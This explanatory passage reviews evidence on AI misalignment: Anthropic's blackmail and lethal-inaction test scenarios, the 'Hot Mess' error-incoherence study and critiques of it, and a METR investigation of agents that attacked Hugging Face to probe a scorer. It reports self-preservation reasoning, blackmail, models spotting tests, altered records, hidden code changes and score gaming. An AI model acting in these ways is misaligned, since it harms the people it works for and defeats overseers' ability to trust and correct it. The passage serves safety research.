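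These tests can't show whether a model represented its own survival as a goal. Claude Opus 4 wrote that “self-preservation is critical” even when the researchers had told it that its replacement would share its values, but Salib warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives it. The tests do show that a model can find a method nobody suggested, even without a goal in its prompt. To come up with blackmail, the model had to connect the affair in one email with the replacement plan in another.

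The scenarios left the models few alternatives. In some versions, other employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind and failed, which made honest persuasion look hopeless. Fortune (2025) reports that most models let the executive die when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. It adds that Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario. The models may also have recognised that the situation was fake. When the researchers asked the models to consider this first, the models behaved better in the runs where they suspected a test. Suspicion may therefore have made the overall rates of harmful behaviour lower than they would be in a real office, though the lack of alternatives tends to raise them.

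Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. But Anthropic did not publish Haiku 4.5's full results. According to a passage from the model's safety report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its responses often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

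*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason through ethical choices, reran versions of the blackmail and espionage scenarios. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit while the model was still deliberating, apparently heading toward a refusal. The paper calls for harder, less well-known scenarios.

A perfect score on a famous test could mean that training removed a harmful tendency, or that it taught the model how to act in that kind of scenario. Anthropic has since tested models in a wider range of simulated jobs and found less dramatic failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

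### Whether errors are coherent or scattered

A system that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail the same way each time, whereas a confused system's failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind.

They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

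error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a door:

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
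|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 metre short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 metre short or 1 metre past, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 metres short or exactly at the door, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The researchers took at least 30 samples for each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities.

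The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more scattered their errors became. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more scattered errors but were about as accurate. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

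Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (scattered error). Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

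Averaging several answers makes errors less scattered. For the third robot in the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance to 0.25 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. A model that is almost never wrong can score close to 1, or almost fully incoherent, if its few errors vary, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also notes that in most of the experiments, bigger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In one family of models, error-incoherence fell with size for four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion either way.

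Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that steadily optimise one thing are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so a model is unlikely to become one without a lot of effort. RobertM's reply, which he had Claude write, is that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces those all the time. Companies are now putting a lot of effort into building agents that stay on course through long tasks.

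Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed with some of these criticisms, saying that the experiments measured only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what this implies for superintelligent systems.

Another reason not to infer much about goals from this measure is that an agent's methods can vary while its goal stays the same. The planner could take any of 55 shortest routes round the person in the bottom row. If it chose among them at random, the squares it crossed would vary a lot from run to run, even though it always ended up in the same place.

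The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about goals that models learn when training rewards the wrong thing.

### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

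About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the researchers running the evaluation had meant to keep them apart. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack “seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer”, the software that would mark the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers.

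The agents' instructions told them to solve security tasks by a permitted method. Some of the tasks could not be solved that way, and many agents looked for another way to get a passing score. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they put much of their effort into getting past a check that OpenAI had not put in place.

This is roughly what the behavioural selection model predicts. Training that rewards passing scores strengthens whatever produces them, which may not be doing the task as instructed. The incident doesn't prove that the motive came from such training, since agents given an impossible task might cheat for other reasons.

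The goal is also hard to classify as simply implicit or explicit. Nobody had written it into the instructions, but the agents discussed it in messages to each other and planned around it. Someone could have found it by reading the messages, but not by checking the instructions alone. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
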